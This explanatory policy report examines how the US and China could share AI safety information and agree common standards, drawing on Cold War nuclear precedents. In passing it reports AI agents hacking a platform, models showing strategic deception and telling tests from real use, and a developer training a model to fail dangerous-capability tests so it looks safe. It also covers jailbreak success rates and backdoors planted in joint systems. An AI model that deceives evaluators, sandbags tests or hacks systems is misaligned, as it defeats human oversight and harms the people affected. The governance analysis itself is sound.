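# Sharing AI Safety Information and Setting Common Model Safety Standards Between Rival States

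## What rival states could tell each other about AI safety

AI safety information is knowledge that helps people find, measure, prevent or respond to harm from artificial intelligence. It ranges from published papers to confidential accident reports. States competing to build the most capable AI have reasons both to share it and to withhold it, because a rival who knows more about safety is less of a danger to everyone but may also become a stronger competitor. The main rivals are the United States and China. They make the world's most powerful models, with China slightly behind, according to *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (The Straits Times, 2026). The leading American developers are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Their Chinese counterparts include DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba. Many Chinese models are open-weight, meaning anyone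 may download the weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model) and run or alter the model.

Some of the harm that such models could do would cross borders. *America and China Can Make AI Safer* (Knight and Singer, 2026), published in Foreign Affairs, points out that a person in any country could use one to engineer a pathogen or attack a power grid, and it would matter little where the developer was based. It cites US government tests of R1-0528, a DeepSeek model that newer ones have since replaced. Standard jailbreaks, tricks for getting round a model's safety controls, drew harmful answers from it 94 percent of the time, against 8 percent for comparable American systems. Cyber incidents can also start without a malicious user. In July 2026, about 700 autonomous OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share open models.

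The remaining danger is loss of control, in which an AI system evades the people who operate it. Severe loss of control is still a forecast, but researchers in both countries look for early signs of it. Knight and Singer report that the Shanghai AI Lab, a state-backed institute, tested 18 language models in July 2025 and found hints of strategic deception in several.

### Kinds of safety information

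The table lists kinds of safety information from least to most sensitive. The order is rough because a vague incident report may reveal less than a detailed test result.

| Kind of information | Who holds it | What the other side would gain | What the holder could lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published research | Universities and companies; already public | Ideas and methods at no cost | Nothing that publication has not already given away |
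| Definitions and risk categories | Governments, standards bodies, expert panels | A vocabulary that makes later reports comparable | Some freedom to define danger in its own way |
| Test methods | Companies, government institutes, independent evaluators | Better tests of its own models, sooner | Know-how that also improves models, if the detail goes too far |
| Test results | Companies, and institutes that test with their consent | Notice of which dangers have arrived | A picture of how capable and how weak its models are |
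| Incident and near-miss reports | The company first; its government only if the company reports | Early warning, and time to look for the same fault at home | Reputation, legal protection, hints about unreleased systems |
| Vulnerabilities and safeguard designs | Companies, security researchers, cyber agencies | The means to repair the same flaw | A head start for attackers, if the flaw is still open |
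| Dangerous-capability test sets | Companies, institutes, weapons and intelligence agencies | A ready-made measure of biological or cyber danger | Secret knowledge about weapons and defences |
| Weights and training details | Companies; public for open-weight models | The model's abilities themselves | Its commercial and strategic lead |

Rival states may disagree even about what counts as AI safety. Beijing long gave priority to what it calls content security, which means blocking politically unwelcome output, and few American officials would accept that as a safety category. *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (Camp and Bachman, 2025), a study for Sandia National Laboratories, lists differing values among the main obstacles to joint work. Knight and Singer think the two governments could still agree on a small set of severe dangers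 that threaten both.

Knight and Singer use the example of a wet-lab study to distinguish a test method from its test set. In the study, researchers of varying skill work in a secure laboratory, and the organisers measure whether help from an AI model lets them make dangerous compounds faster or more accurately than the published literature alone would. Two governments could compare their laboratory security rules and the harmless experiments they use as stand-ins for dangerous ones. They would withhold the exact biological knowledge that marks a model as dangerous, and the elicitation techniques that bring out a model's best performance, because developers can also use those techniques to make a model more useful.

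Knight and Singer divide safeguards in a similar way. Content filters, usage restrictions and limits on what a model may execute sit outside the model, so engineers can discuss them without revealing how they built the model. Knight and Singer think engineers should not discuss safeguards that need access to a model's inner workings.

Existing public databases of AI incidents rely on news articles, according to *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025). A rival would most want the incident reports that never reached the press, and a government depends on its own companies for those. The same is true of most items in the lower half of the table. In the United States, about nine agencies hold some relevant expertise, but none is clearly responsible for model evaluation, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap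 for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026). A presidential order began to set up a classified testing process in June 2026, but the process is voluntary. Responsibility in China is similarly muddled among ministries. Officials who meet to exchange test results may therefore have few to share.

### Working in parallel, working together, and agreeing a standard

States can cooperate without working jointly. Bucknall and colleagues divide *cooperation* into *coordination*, in which parties acknowledge shared views or agree on common goals and then pursue them separately, and *collaboration*, in which parties pursue shared goals through joint activity. Ministers from 27 countries and the European Union coordinated when they affirmed common aims for AI in the 2024 Seoul Ministerial Statement. The British and American AI safety institutes, government-backed bodies that test models, collaborated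 when they ran a joint test. Collaboration usually reveals more about each side, because the other sees how it works as well as what it concludes.

Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, describes an even looser arrangement called "AI safety in parallel". Each country reduces the risks of its own systems because it judges this to be in its own interest, whatever the other does. The two countries use talks to pass on warnings and good practice. Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, treats binding agreements as a bonus.

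Sharing information also differs from agreeing on a standard. A government could tell its rival how it tests models for help with pathogens without committing to anything further. Under a standard, both would accept that a model with a given result must have stronger protection or must not go on sale. In one respect a standard is easier than sharing, because neither side has to reveal a secret. Bucknall and colleagues note that people who write shared protocols mostly codify what all sides already know. A standard is harder politically, and it also depends on compliance, since it constrains only the states that keep to it. A government can use a test method it has received whatever the sender does next.

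### What the two countries already exchange

American and Chinese researchers wrote more than 46,000 AI papers together over a decade, more than researchers from any other pair of countries, according to The National's *How US and China collaborate on AI despite rivalry* (2025). The figure comes from the Emerging Technology Observatory, a data project at Georgetown University, and covers all kinds of AI research.

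Bucknall and colleagues found that China overtook Britain in 2017 as the most frequent foreign partner of American authors on AI safety papers, and that it stayed first in every later year for which they had complete data. Most American safety papers, however, have no foreign co-author.

The United States and China both have something to contribute. In *Still a drop in the bucket*, the Emerging Technology Observatory counted 11,829 English-language articles on AI safety published from 2019 to 2024 with at least one author at an American organisation, 21 percent of the world total, and 6,772 with at least one at a Chinese organisation, 12 percent. Chinese output grew by 365 percent over the period and American output by 66 percent. These figures are estimates, because a machine-learning model picks out the articles under a very broad definition of safety and makes some mistakes. They also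 omit work that appeared only in Chinese.

Will Knight's *An analysis of 5,290 AI research papers at NeurIPS*, written for WIRED, gives a narrower and more recent count. It found that American and Chinese laboratories collaborated on 141 papers at the 2025 meeting of NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences, compared with 134 of 4,497 in 2024. Their share of all papers fell from 3.0 to 2.7 percent. These joint papers, too, cover AI in general, not just safety.

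Co-authors share information they already plan to publish. Governments took a more deliberate step in November 2023, when Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. In the Bletchley Declaration, the signatories agreed that many AI risks "are inherently international in nature, and so are best addressed through international cooperation". The United States and China both signed, as Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation, recorded in *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024).

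The summit also commissioned a regular study of the evidence. The second edition, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, came out in February 2026 with contributions from over 100 experts, led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The United Nations, the European Union, the OECD and 29 countries, including China but not the United States, each nominated an adviser. Seven months earlier, the British government's *International AI Safety Report: expert advisory panel members* (2025) still listed nominees from both countries: Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and Abby Warren, a lawyer at the US Department of Commerce. According to Bengio, the United States commented on drafts of the new edition but then declined to back the final text, and its reasons remain unclear.

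Although the US government was absent, researchers from Stanford and MIT helped write the 2026 edition, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft reviewed it. Two professors at Tsinghua University in Beijing, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, served as senior advisers, but the list of industry reviewers includes no Chinese developer. China backed the report, but the national nominees gave technical feedback and endorsed no policy, and Bengio and colleagues state that the text does not necessarily represent the views of any government that supported it.

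The study gives rival states a common account of the evidence, including bad news. It warns, for instance, that safety testing before release has become less reliable because models now more often distinguish a test from real use. Officials in Beijing and Washington can both start from that finding. But the study synthesizes existing research, so it reveals little of what companies and agencies keep confidential.

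Other contacts are similarly modest. Two Americans and two Chinese are among the 40 members of a United Nations scientific panel on AI whose term began in February 2026, according to IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI*. In March, researchers from the US-based Safe AI Forum met scholars at Fudan University in Shanghai to compare how each country regulates frontier AI, according to China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation*. The two governments held an official dialogue later that year.

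### The case for exchange and the case against

Knight and Singer argue from self-interest. If a Chinese model with weak safeguards can help someone attack an American hospital, then better safeguards in China protect Americans, and the same holds in reverse. Each country would therefore protect itself by helping the other with testing. They add that competitors have accepted common rules before, citing Boeing and Airbus, which compete under shared safety standards. The comparison is weak because the two companies come from allied countries.

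Their gene-editing example is closer. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the genes of newborn twins. After an international outcry, Beijing outlawed unauthorised editing of this kind and brought many of its rules into line with Western ones, at least on paper. Yet China gave up little of strategic value by doing so, and it could give up much more by adopting a safeguard that delays a frontier model.

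Sheehan argues that leaders on either side who hear nothing about the other's safety tests will assume there are none, and will feel pressure to cut their own. Conversation can correct this even without trust. An American official can't take a Chinese counterpart's word that a risk is receiving serious attention, but a few hours of detailed questions will often show whether anyone has thought about it. Experts in China have made similar appeals. A commentary from Tsinghua CISS, a security studies centre in Beijing, describes growing recognition that some AI risks are too large for any one country. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) supports starting talks early, drawing on nuclear history to suggest that states which have dealt with each other before find it easier to share safety technology when they need to.

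The case against sharing safety information starts from the value of leading in AI. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote on 12 September 2026 that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger for the US and the world", as quoted in The Straits Times. His essay called for a slowdown on safety grounds, but its premise supports an argument against sharing, whether or not he would make it. If the outcome depends on who leads, then anything that narrows the American lead makes AI more dangerous. RAND cautions that technology for making AI safer is frequently dual-use. For example, reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, made models both better behaved and more capable. A government also cannot take back information once it has disclosed it.

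*Xi Comes to Washington* (Harding, 2026) is a brief for the September summit from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. It advises officials to doubt that any guardrail they cannot enforce or verify will restrain China, and warns them against trading lasting strategic advantages for brief diplomatic gains. Harding does not discuss the exchange of safety information as such. His objection is strong against an unverified standard, which would bind only the side that keeps its word, but weaker against a shared test method, which Chinese developers would have their own reasons to use.

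Much depends on whether states can share safety information without also passing on capability. Sheehan's rule of thumb is that Americans should want even an adversary to adopt a technique that makes a model 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable. The rule is sensible but hard to apply, because he gives no way to measure either figure and officials would have to guess.

The benefits of sharing are also uneven for now. Knight and Singer concede that China lacks the infrastructure that the United States has for measuring catastrophic risk, so technical knowledge would at first flow mostly from the United States to China. Sheehan replies that China has four years of practice registering and testing models under mandatory rules, and that the next advance in safety research may well be Chinese.

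Neither Sheehan nor Harding would loosen American controls on advanced chips in return for Chinese promises about safety. Beijing says it takes AI safety seriously but objects to measures that could stop it from catching up. George Chen of The Asia Group, an American advisory firm, told The Straits Times that China regards Washington's "zero sum" attitude as the main problem. Beijing may therefore see an American proposal for a common standard as another way to keep China behind the United States.

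## A 2025 study of which safety research is safe to share

Sharing some kinds of safety research gives rivals more capability than sharing others. In 2025 Bucknall and colleagues compared the risks rivals would face in working together on four areas of safety research: verification, protocols, infrastructure and evaluations. International cooperation in these areas had already begun or had prominent advocates. They judged cooperation on verification and protocols less challenging for rivals than cooperation on infrastructure and evaluations, but did not advise against any of the four.

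The study has 22 authors from universities and research institutes in North America and Europe, none of whom lists an affiliation with a Chinese institution or an AI developer. They saw a gap in government guidance for researchers with partners in a rival state. Governments tell these researchers to check a partner's identity, possible military links and presence on sanctions lists, but say little about the technology itself. A foreign laboratory could pass every check and still learn a technique from the project that its partners' government would have wanted to withhold.

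The study grades each area for each risk by structured judgement, reasoning from a list of risks taken from game-theoretic accounts of how states cooperate and compete. It uses no measurements and describes no vote, survey or other formal procedure for collecting expert opinion. The grades run from "minimal" to "moderate", and the study doesn't define either word. Readers can check the arguments, but they can't tell how far apart two grades are.

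### Four ways in which cooperation can go wrong

Joint safety research may advance AI capabilities worldwide, because some safety techniques also improve a model's general performance. Bucknall and colleagues call these side effects capability externalities and, like RAND, give reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) as their example. A state might object because it had hoped to be the only one with the new capability. It might also object because it thinks the capability is too dangerous for anyone to have, but that would be a reason not to do the research even alone.

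Cooperation may also help the rival more than it helps the state working with it. This risk is greatest for a state in the lead, because if a shared technique brings both sides' models up to the same level, the side that started behind gains more. The rival may also benefit without the project's result, by learning from the people, knowledge and computers it has access to during the work.

Cooperating on AI safety may expose secrets that have nothing to do with AI. For example, if two governments want to properly estimate how much damage an AI-driven cyberattack could do to their networks, each might have to describe its networks to a state that could one day attack them.

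A hostile partner could also misuse the computers and data that others contributed. Or it could plant a backdoor, a hidden flaw that would let it into a jointly built system later.

The study does not present this list as complete. The list covers technical risks but not diplomatic ones, such as those that worry Harding.

### How the four areas fare

The table gives the study's sixteen grades.

| Area | Advances capabilities worldwide | Advances the rival's capabilities in particular | Exposes other sensitive information | Gives a hostile partner an opening |
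|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal/moderate | Minimal/moderate |
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal/moderate | Minimal/moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal/moderate | Minimal/moderate | Moderate | Minimal/moderate |

No grade is worse than "moderate". Verification does only half a step better than evaluations on three of the risks, and no better on the risk of a hostile partner. On these grades, a government worried mainly about backdoors would have no reason to prefer verification.

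**Verification** means checking whether a claim about a model, a training run or a computing site is true. An inspector might check how much computing power a developer used to train a model, or whether it used a particular dataset. Bucknall and colleagues grade this area well because a check only confirms or refutes a claim one side has already made. Confirming that a developer used a dataset it has named reveals less than finding out from scratch what data it used. The two sides can also agree beforehand on what to check. Bucknall and colleagues compare this to the Open Skies Treaty, which lets states fly over each other's territory, but only with certified sensors of an agreed resolution.

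Some kinds of verification are riskier. Formal verification, which tries to prove mathematically that a system meets a specification, can reveal properties of a model that its own developers did not know about. Checks built into hardware may require deep knowledge of a rival's chips, and an inspector who counts the chips in a data centre will also see its security measures. A state that helps build a checking tool could hide a flaw in it and later use the flaw to fake compliance. The study's proposed remedy is to develop the tools in the open and pay people who find faults. Joint development also makes each side more likely to trust the tools.

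*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) goes further, arguing that verification technology by its nature favours collaboration because every country gains when all adopt the same tools. It cites the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which the United States and the Soviet Union tested seismic methods of checking compliance with a treaty limit on nuclear tests. But the AI tools are not ready. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) lists verification between countries among the open technical problems and adds that it will also take expertise in designing institutions. Bucknall and colleagues themselves call formal methods for language models "severely underdeveloped". They rate joint research on verification favourably, but that does not mean Washington and Beijing could check each other's compliance with a safety agreement today.

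**Protocols** are written procedures and best practices. In the study, they include companies' safety frameworks, common definitions of an AI incident, security standards, and reviews of evidence such as the *International AI Safety Report*. This is the only area with four "minimal" grades. Protocol writers draw on shared knowledge and can leave out subjects that touch on national security, and nobody has to handle anyone else's model. The work is easier still when a protocol specifies outcomes instead of actions. For example, it could require that a company be able to withstand a certain kind of theft without prescribing how.

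**Infrastructure** covers the hardware, software and organisations that support safety research from outside the model. It includes free testing programs, such as Inspect, from the British AI safety institute, and Project Moonshot, from Singapore. Sharing these reveals little. It also includes shared computer clusters, which can be used for harmful projects if they are powerful enough to run large safety experiments. But according to the study, partners on a shared system have a better chance of noticing what a rival does there. This helps only while the rival stays on the shared system, and it could learn from the joint work and then continue at home.

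**Evaluations** are only partly safe to share. Testing a model does not in itself improve it, and many tests involve no secrets. Rivals could jointly test whether models spread falsehoods or show bias, and they would do better together than alone at testing models in many languages. The risk comes partly from elicitation, the techniques testers use to find out what a model can really do. Researchers found, for example, that models did much better on many tasks when told to "think step by step", and some developers have since put this into the standing instructions of their reasoning models. A rival that learns a better elicitation technique may likewise use it to improve its own models.

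A good test for dangerous capabilities can also help a developer who wants a model to assist with weapons, because it gives them a way to measure progress. Writing such a test takes specialist knowledge of weapons or cyberattacks, which a government may not want to reveal. Joint testing exercises, in which a partner gets access to the model itself, could let a rival tamper with the model or the testing system, though according to the study a rival would be unlikely to do so completely undetected.

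### A training method, a test set and a security standard

The grades describe whole areas, so they are only a first guess about any particular item. For example, a new training method that makes models follow instructions more reliably is safety work, because people can't control a model that ignores them. It also clearly has a capability externality, since customers want models that do as they ask. Bucknall and colleagues don't grade training methods, but both of their concerns about capability apply to this one.

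How strongly they apply depends on who already has the method. Developers everywhere know the basic form of RLHF, so a government would lose nothing by discussing it. An unpublished refinement that only one company has would help every competitor who received it, especially those furthest behind. A method that taught models only to refuse requests about weapons would be easier to share, because it would add little to their general usefulness. A warning that some method had failed would be even easier to share, because a rival could avoid the mistake without learning how to build anything.

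Sharing a test set for biological-weapons knowledge would do little for a model's general ability, but it raises different concerns. The questions and answers contain expert knowledge, and the choice of questions shows which steps a government thinks an attacker would find hardest. A weapons programme could use the scores to guide the development of its own model. A dishonest developer could train a model to fail exactly those questions so that it looks safe.

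Most of these problems would go away if the questions came from published textbooks, but the test would then be a weaker measure of real danger. A government could also keep the questions secret and share only its conclusion that a particular model had become dangerous. A technical option between these two is a secure environment in which one side tests a model without showing its questions to the other. Bucknall and colleagues cite early demonstrations of this.

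A common standard for securing weights should be the easiest of the three because it falls under protocols. Under the study's proposal, rivals would agree on a general technical framework while each company kept its own security measures confidential. The study suggests joint research on cryptography suited to very large models. It also suggests developing ways for outsiders to confirm that a company protects its weights without gaining access to them, and cites nuclear safeguards inspections as a precedent. A third component would be a common interface for hardware security modules, which are tamper-resistant devices that guard secret keys. International cryptographic standards offer some encouragement, because countries have agreed on shared requirements while keeping their own implementations secure.

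The study warns that shared work must not reveal weaknesses in existing systems, but a standard that described known weaknesses in enough detail to fix them might reveal them. States also have a motive to resist an effective standard, which the study does not discuss. Both governments want to keep model weights away from criminals, but a standard that did so would also stop each government's spies from stealing the other country's weights. Such a standard would do nothing for open-weight models.

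### What the grades leave out

Bucknall and colleagues do not claim to have identified the most suitable areas for cooperation, and they say their selection is not comprehensive. They take no position on whether governments' current precautions are sufficient. They also did not study the benefits of cooperating in each area, and they recommend that later research do so.

The grades leave out benefits, which matters most to anyone who wants to use them, because low risk is a weak reason to do something that achieves little. Methods for labelling AI-generated pictures, for example, fall under verification. Rivals could probably develop them together at small risk, but labelling pictures would not stop anyone from making a pathogen. Tests for dangerous biological knowledge carry more risk but might prevent far more harm, so a government that could hold only one meeting might reasonably choose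 to work on the tests.

The areas are also very broad. The study calls elicitation techniques potentially "particularly sensitive", yet it rates evaluations as a whole only "minimal/moderate" for how much they could help a rival, because the rating also covers tests that reveal nothing sensitive. Similarly, the single row for infrastructure covers both a free testing program and a cluster of advanced chips. An official who used the table as a checklist could refuse to share the program or agree to share an elicitation technique, and either decision would probably be wrong.

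Researchers often can't separate safety from capability. The study covers this problem in its account of capability externalities, but its four areas are mostly about checking, describing and testing models. It does not grade research on making the models themselves behave better, where safety and capability are hardest to separate. That choice may partly explain the mild grades.

The study's grades for protocols probably understate the political risk. It rates the risk of protocols giving a hostile partner an opening as "minimal" because the people who write them do not touch any AI system. But a state can also gain an advantage through the standard itself. World Trade Organisation rules require countries to use international standards in place of domestic ones, so that they do not favour their own firms. According to the study, this gives Chinese actors cover to impose on foreign companies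 in China standards that they had largely pushed through an international body. The study treats such behaviour as the exception and concludes that the main standards bodies still work well, but it also warns that political pressure could lower the scientific quality of a protocol.

The study cites the interim edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, to which the United States and China both contributed, as evidence that very different states can build a shared scientific understanding of AI. The United States has since declined to back the 2026 edition, which shows that low technical risk does not guarantee continued cooperation.

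### The Singapore Consensus

A larger group produced a similar but more generous list in *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Tegmark, Mindermann, Casper and colleagues, 2025). It came out of a meeting in Singapore on 26 April 2025, where more than 100 people from 11 countries sought to agree on priorities for safety research. Contributors took part as individuals and included researchers from Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Lab, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, so it had the Chinese and industry participation that the study by Bucknall and colleagues lacked. However, it is not independent confirmation of that study, because five people, including Yoshua Bengio, contributed to both.

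Tegmark and colleagues describe "areas of mutual interest", meaning research and information that developers would benefit from sharing widely, even with competitors. They list certain verification mechanisms, risk-management standards and risk evaluations, citing Bucknall and colleagues for all three, although that study put evaluations among the harder areas. They also list carefully defined risk thresholds, records of serious incidents, and assessments of how well companies' safety frameworks work.

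The disagreement over evaluations is smaller than it looks. Tegmark and colleagues count only some research on dangerous capabilities as a mutual interest. Their example is a company or country that discovers a new system poses a global risk of criminal misuse and tells others so they can reduce the danger. They warn that sharing methods for eliciting more dangerous capabilities could be sensitive. This distinction between a finding and the technique behind it is more useful to an official than a single grade for all evaluations.

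A second meeting in May 2026 produced *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026). Bucknall contributed, as did employees of Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei. The new edition keeps the earlier areas of mutual interest but defines them more cautiously, as work with "minimal downside risks" for collaborators. It also makes an exception for sensitive intellectual property.

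The new edition adds two areas, managing risks from open-weight models and sharing filters that remove harmful material, such as bioweapon protocols, from training data. It adds open-weight models because they cross borders and no single developer can control them after release. Casper and colleagues argue that filters are easy to share and that no developer gains from training on harmful material. They cite O'Brien and colleagues, who found in 2025 that a model trained without text on biological hazards was more than ten times as resistant to learning the subject later as models with safeguards added after the main training.

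The case for sharing filters is good, but less simple than the study suggests. A filter has to recognise what it removes, so someone could run it in reverse to find the most dangerous passages in a large collection of text. A filter that looked for broad topics would reveal little, but one that experts had tuned to pick out the crucial steps in making a weapon would raise much the same problem as the biological test set.

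The 2025 warning about elicitation does not recur in the corresponding passage of the 2026 edition. There, Casper and colleagues call better evaluation of dangerous capabilities a shared global interest and say it may be critical within several months. They also want evaluation reports to document the elicitation procedure, because results may depend heavily on how the testers set up the model. This is sound science, since two governments can't compare scores if neither knows how the other obtained them. But documenting the procedure would disclose the part of a test that Bucknall and colleagues considered most useful to a rival. A general description might be enough for a comparison, though neither edition specifies how much detail would be too much.

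*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) discusses alignment, the work of making AI systems behave as people intend, which is outside the four areas. It suggests that joint safety research might succeed even if other international initiatives fail, and that all countries have an incentive to spread solutions to alignment. As a precedent, it cites the American decision during the Cold War to share information about permissive action links, which prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The comparison is encouraging for any alignment technique that only restricts a system, as these links do, but RLHF does more than that.

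## Nuclear safety technology shared between Cold War rivals

Permissive action links (PALs) are coded locks on nuclear weapons. The United States developed them for its own arsenal and then, in the early 1960s, told the Soviet Union the basic idea. Advocates of sharing AI safety methods with China often cite that decision. The precedent fits some methods better than others, and later American nuclear contacts with China are less encouraging.

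### What Washington told Moscow about locks

The United States first wanted locks on nuclear weapons because, by the early 1960s, it had placed them with NATO commands in Europe, including some with allied forces. Officials feared that an ally might seize a weapon or that a deranged person might fire one, according to the National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents. President Kennedy stopped sending more weapons until there were plans to lock them. On 6 June, in the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962), he committed the government to buying locks for every nuclear weapon assigned to NATO commands, including those with American forces.

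A coded lock on a Soviet missile would also protect Americans, since it could stop a Soviet officer from starting a war on his own. By the usual account, the Kennedy administration therefore shared the general idea that a weapon could carry such a lock and that higher authority could hold the code. It kept secret the circuit designs and anything about how a lock fitted into a warhead. It shared the idea informally, through a public speech that John McNaughton, the Pentagon's chief lawyer, gave in Michigan in December 1962. He described the locks in the hope that Moscow would copy them.

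Nobody outside Russia can say with confidence how much this achieved. Soviet weapons later had locks, but Soviet leaders had strong reasons to keep nuclear weapons from rebellious officers and might have thought of locks anyway. The United States gave up very little through the disclosure, so it was probably worthwhile even if it only brought Soviet locks forward by a year or two.

### Why some safety technology is easier to share

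In *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (European Journal of International Relations, 2024), the American political scientist Jeffrey Ding examines when states share nuclear safety technology with rivals. He compares American dealings with the Soviet Union in the early 1960s and, later, with Russia, China and Pakistan. He argues that a government's wish to make a rival safer isn't enough, because much depends on how complex the technology is. An engineer can design a coded lock for a bomb after hearing that one is possible. More complex devices depend on tacit knowledge, which people acquire by working together and can't easily write down. Passing it on takes long contact between specialists who trust each other, during which each side may learn secrets about the other's weapons.

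Permissive action links (PALs) became harder to explain without revealing details of the weapon's design. The first were fairly simple devices that engineers could add to an existing weapon, while later ones were built into the warhead's electronics. An American who explained a modern PAL in the 1990s would have had to reveal much more about the weapon than McNaughton did in 1962.

Russia in the 1990s fits the theory well. American and Russian weapons scientists already knew each other when the Soviet Union collapsed, and they then worked together to secure Russian nuclear material. China is a harder case, because the exchange ended for political reasons before anyone found out whether the technology was too complex to share.

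### China's request for locks

In 1982 Harold Agnew, a former director of the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory, became the first Westerner to visit China's nuclear test site at Lop Nur. His hosts asked for American help with permissive action links (PALs), which prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons, and he took the request back to Washington. The Department of Energy refused, saying the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty did not allow it. *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (Hecker, 2026) recounts the episode and adds that Agnew thought the refusal very short-sighted.

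The legal reason looks weak. The treaty forbids giving nuclear weapons to anyone and helping non-nuclear states build them. A lock is not a weapon, and China had tested its first bomb in 1964. Officials may have worried that any useful explanation of a lock would reveal details of warhead design, which would be a better reason.

Siegfried Hecker, who directed Los Alamos from 1986 to 1997, spent years arguing for contacts with China, so his account is partly advocacy. In 1994 he and his colleagues told the Department of Energy that China had built its arsenal mainly for reliability and relied on careful handling to keep it safe. Chinese weapons apparently lacked one-point safety, a design that prevents a nuclear explosion if the conventional explosive accidentally goes off at a single point. They also seemed to lack the less sensitive explosives that make such an accident unlikely. The Americans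 thought Russia might already have helped China with locks by then. If so, the U.S. refusal to share lock technology hadn't kept it from China but had deprived the United States of a chance to learn how China controlled its weapons.

In July 1994 the State Department approved exchanges between American and Chinese laboratories, but limited them to non-proliferation and the safeguarding of nuclear material. Officials from six parts of the US government oversaw every contact. According to Hecker, most of Washington worried about Chinese espionage and possible Chinese links to the missile and nuclear programmes of Pakistan and North Korea. The programme still produced a useful week-long demonstration in Beijing in June 1998, where the two sides showed Chinese officials how to combine technologies for guarding and accounting for nuclear material. But the Americans lost touch with most of the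 Chinese weapons scientists they had met, and talks on making warheads safer never got going.

The exchanges stopped after a congressional committee under Christopher Cox reported in 1999 that China had stolen the designs of advanced American warheads. Scholars at Stanford criticised the Cox Report for making alarming claims without adequate evidence. A government panel under Admiral David Jeremiah confirmed that China had obtained classified design information through espionage and that this had probably sped up its work. The panel concluded that China had more likely used the information to guide its own designs than to copy American ones. It also urged the government to weigh the value of scientific contacts before cutting them, but Congress ignored this advice.

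China also had a grievance. The Cox Report had embarrassed General Qian Shaojun, a senior figure in China's weapons programme, and his colleagues at home, where people came to believe that their famous weapons were copies. When the Americans tried to resume contact in 2003, Qian asked for a letter stating that the past cooperation had been legal and mutually beneficial. The Bush administration would accept "legal" but not "beneficial", and Qian would not drop the demand. Both governments wanted to resume the exchanges, but this disagreement prevented it, and the Obama administration didn't supply the letter either.

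Civilian institutes could still cooperate. Before the 2008 Beijing Olympics, American laboratories and Chinese agencies improved security at 11 facilities that held radioactive material. Stanford University ran technical workshops with Chinese nuclear experts from 2014 to 2020. *Technical Cooperation on Nuclear Risk Reduction with China* (Brandt and Hecker, 2023) traces these workshops to long-standing ties between scientists in the two countries. Official engagement has since stopped again. In July 2026, experts from both countries met unofficially at a nuclear security centre outside Beijing, according to NTI (2026), an American non-profit that helped host the meeting. The two governments had opened the centre together ten years earlier.

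Hecker thinks that Chinese scientists were less interested in American weapon designs than in how American laboratories worked, because knowing how to run a laboratory stays useful long after a design is out of date. China later rebuilt its weapons academy as a modern scientific institution, apparently on the American model. Hecker uses this to argue that China did not succeed mainly by theft. But it also suggests that contacts can strengthen a rival even when nobody discloses a secret, a risk that Bucknall and colleagues also list.

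### The Joint Verification Experiment

Americans benefited from locks on Soviet weapons even without inspecting them, but limits on nuclear tests had to be verified. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which President Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed in July 1974, capped underground tests at 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993) reports that an American arms control official had recommended 75 kilotons and Nixon had proposed 100, before the Pentagon insisted on at least 150. The higher limit interfered least with American weapons plans.

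Both countries said they kept to the limit from 1976, but the US Senate did not consent to ratification until 1990. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation (2017) attributes the delay to the need to agree on verification first. Van der Vink and Paine think the larger obstacle was a dispute within the US government over whether to restrict testing at all. Paine was not neutral, since he worked for an environmental group that wanted a complete ban, but the technical history mostly supports their view.

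At first each side estimated the other's yields from earthquake monitoring stations outside the country. The stations measured the strength of the seismic waves and converted it into a yield with a formula:

magnitude = A + B log(yield) + correction

American scientists calculated A and B from explosions of known size, mostly in Nevada. Hot rock beneath Nevada weakens seismic waves, but the rock beneath the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan does not, so a bomb of the same size looks bigger in Kazakhstan. The correction was meant to account for this difference. The need for it had been clear since 1965, when the Nevada formula gave a yield of 300 kilotons for an 80-kiloton American test in Alaska.

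In 1977 an air force review panel recommended a correction only about half as large as the data suggested, to avoid underestimating Soviet tests. As a result, some legal tests appeared to break the limit, and American officials spent most of the 1980s accusing the Soviet Union of "likely" violations.

They also misdescribed the remaining error. Seismic estimates had an uncertainty of a factor of two, which meant that 95 percent of measurements of a 150-kiloton test would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. Pentagon witnesses told Congress that a test measured at 150 kilotons might therefore really have been 300. This was possible, but the chance that a 300-kiloton test would be measured at 150 or less was under one in 40, and it was just as likely to be measured at more than 600, so no government could count on the error to hide its cheating. Scientists could also reduce the error by combining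 different kinds of seismic wave. If each of *Z* independent methods has an uncertainty factor of *K*, the combined factor is *K* to the power of 1/√*Z*, so two methods with a factor of two each give about 1.6, and three give about 1.5.

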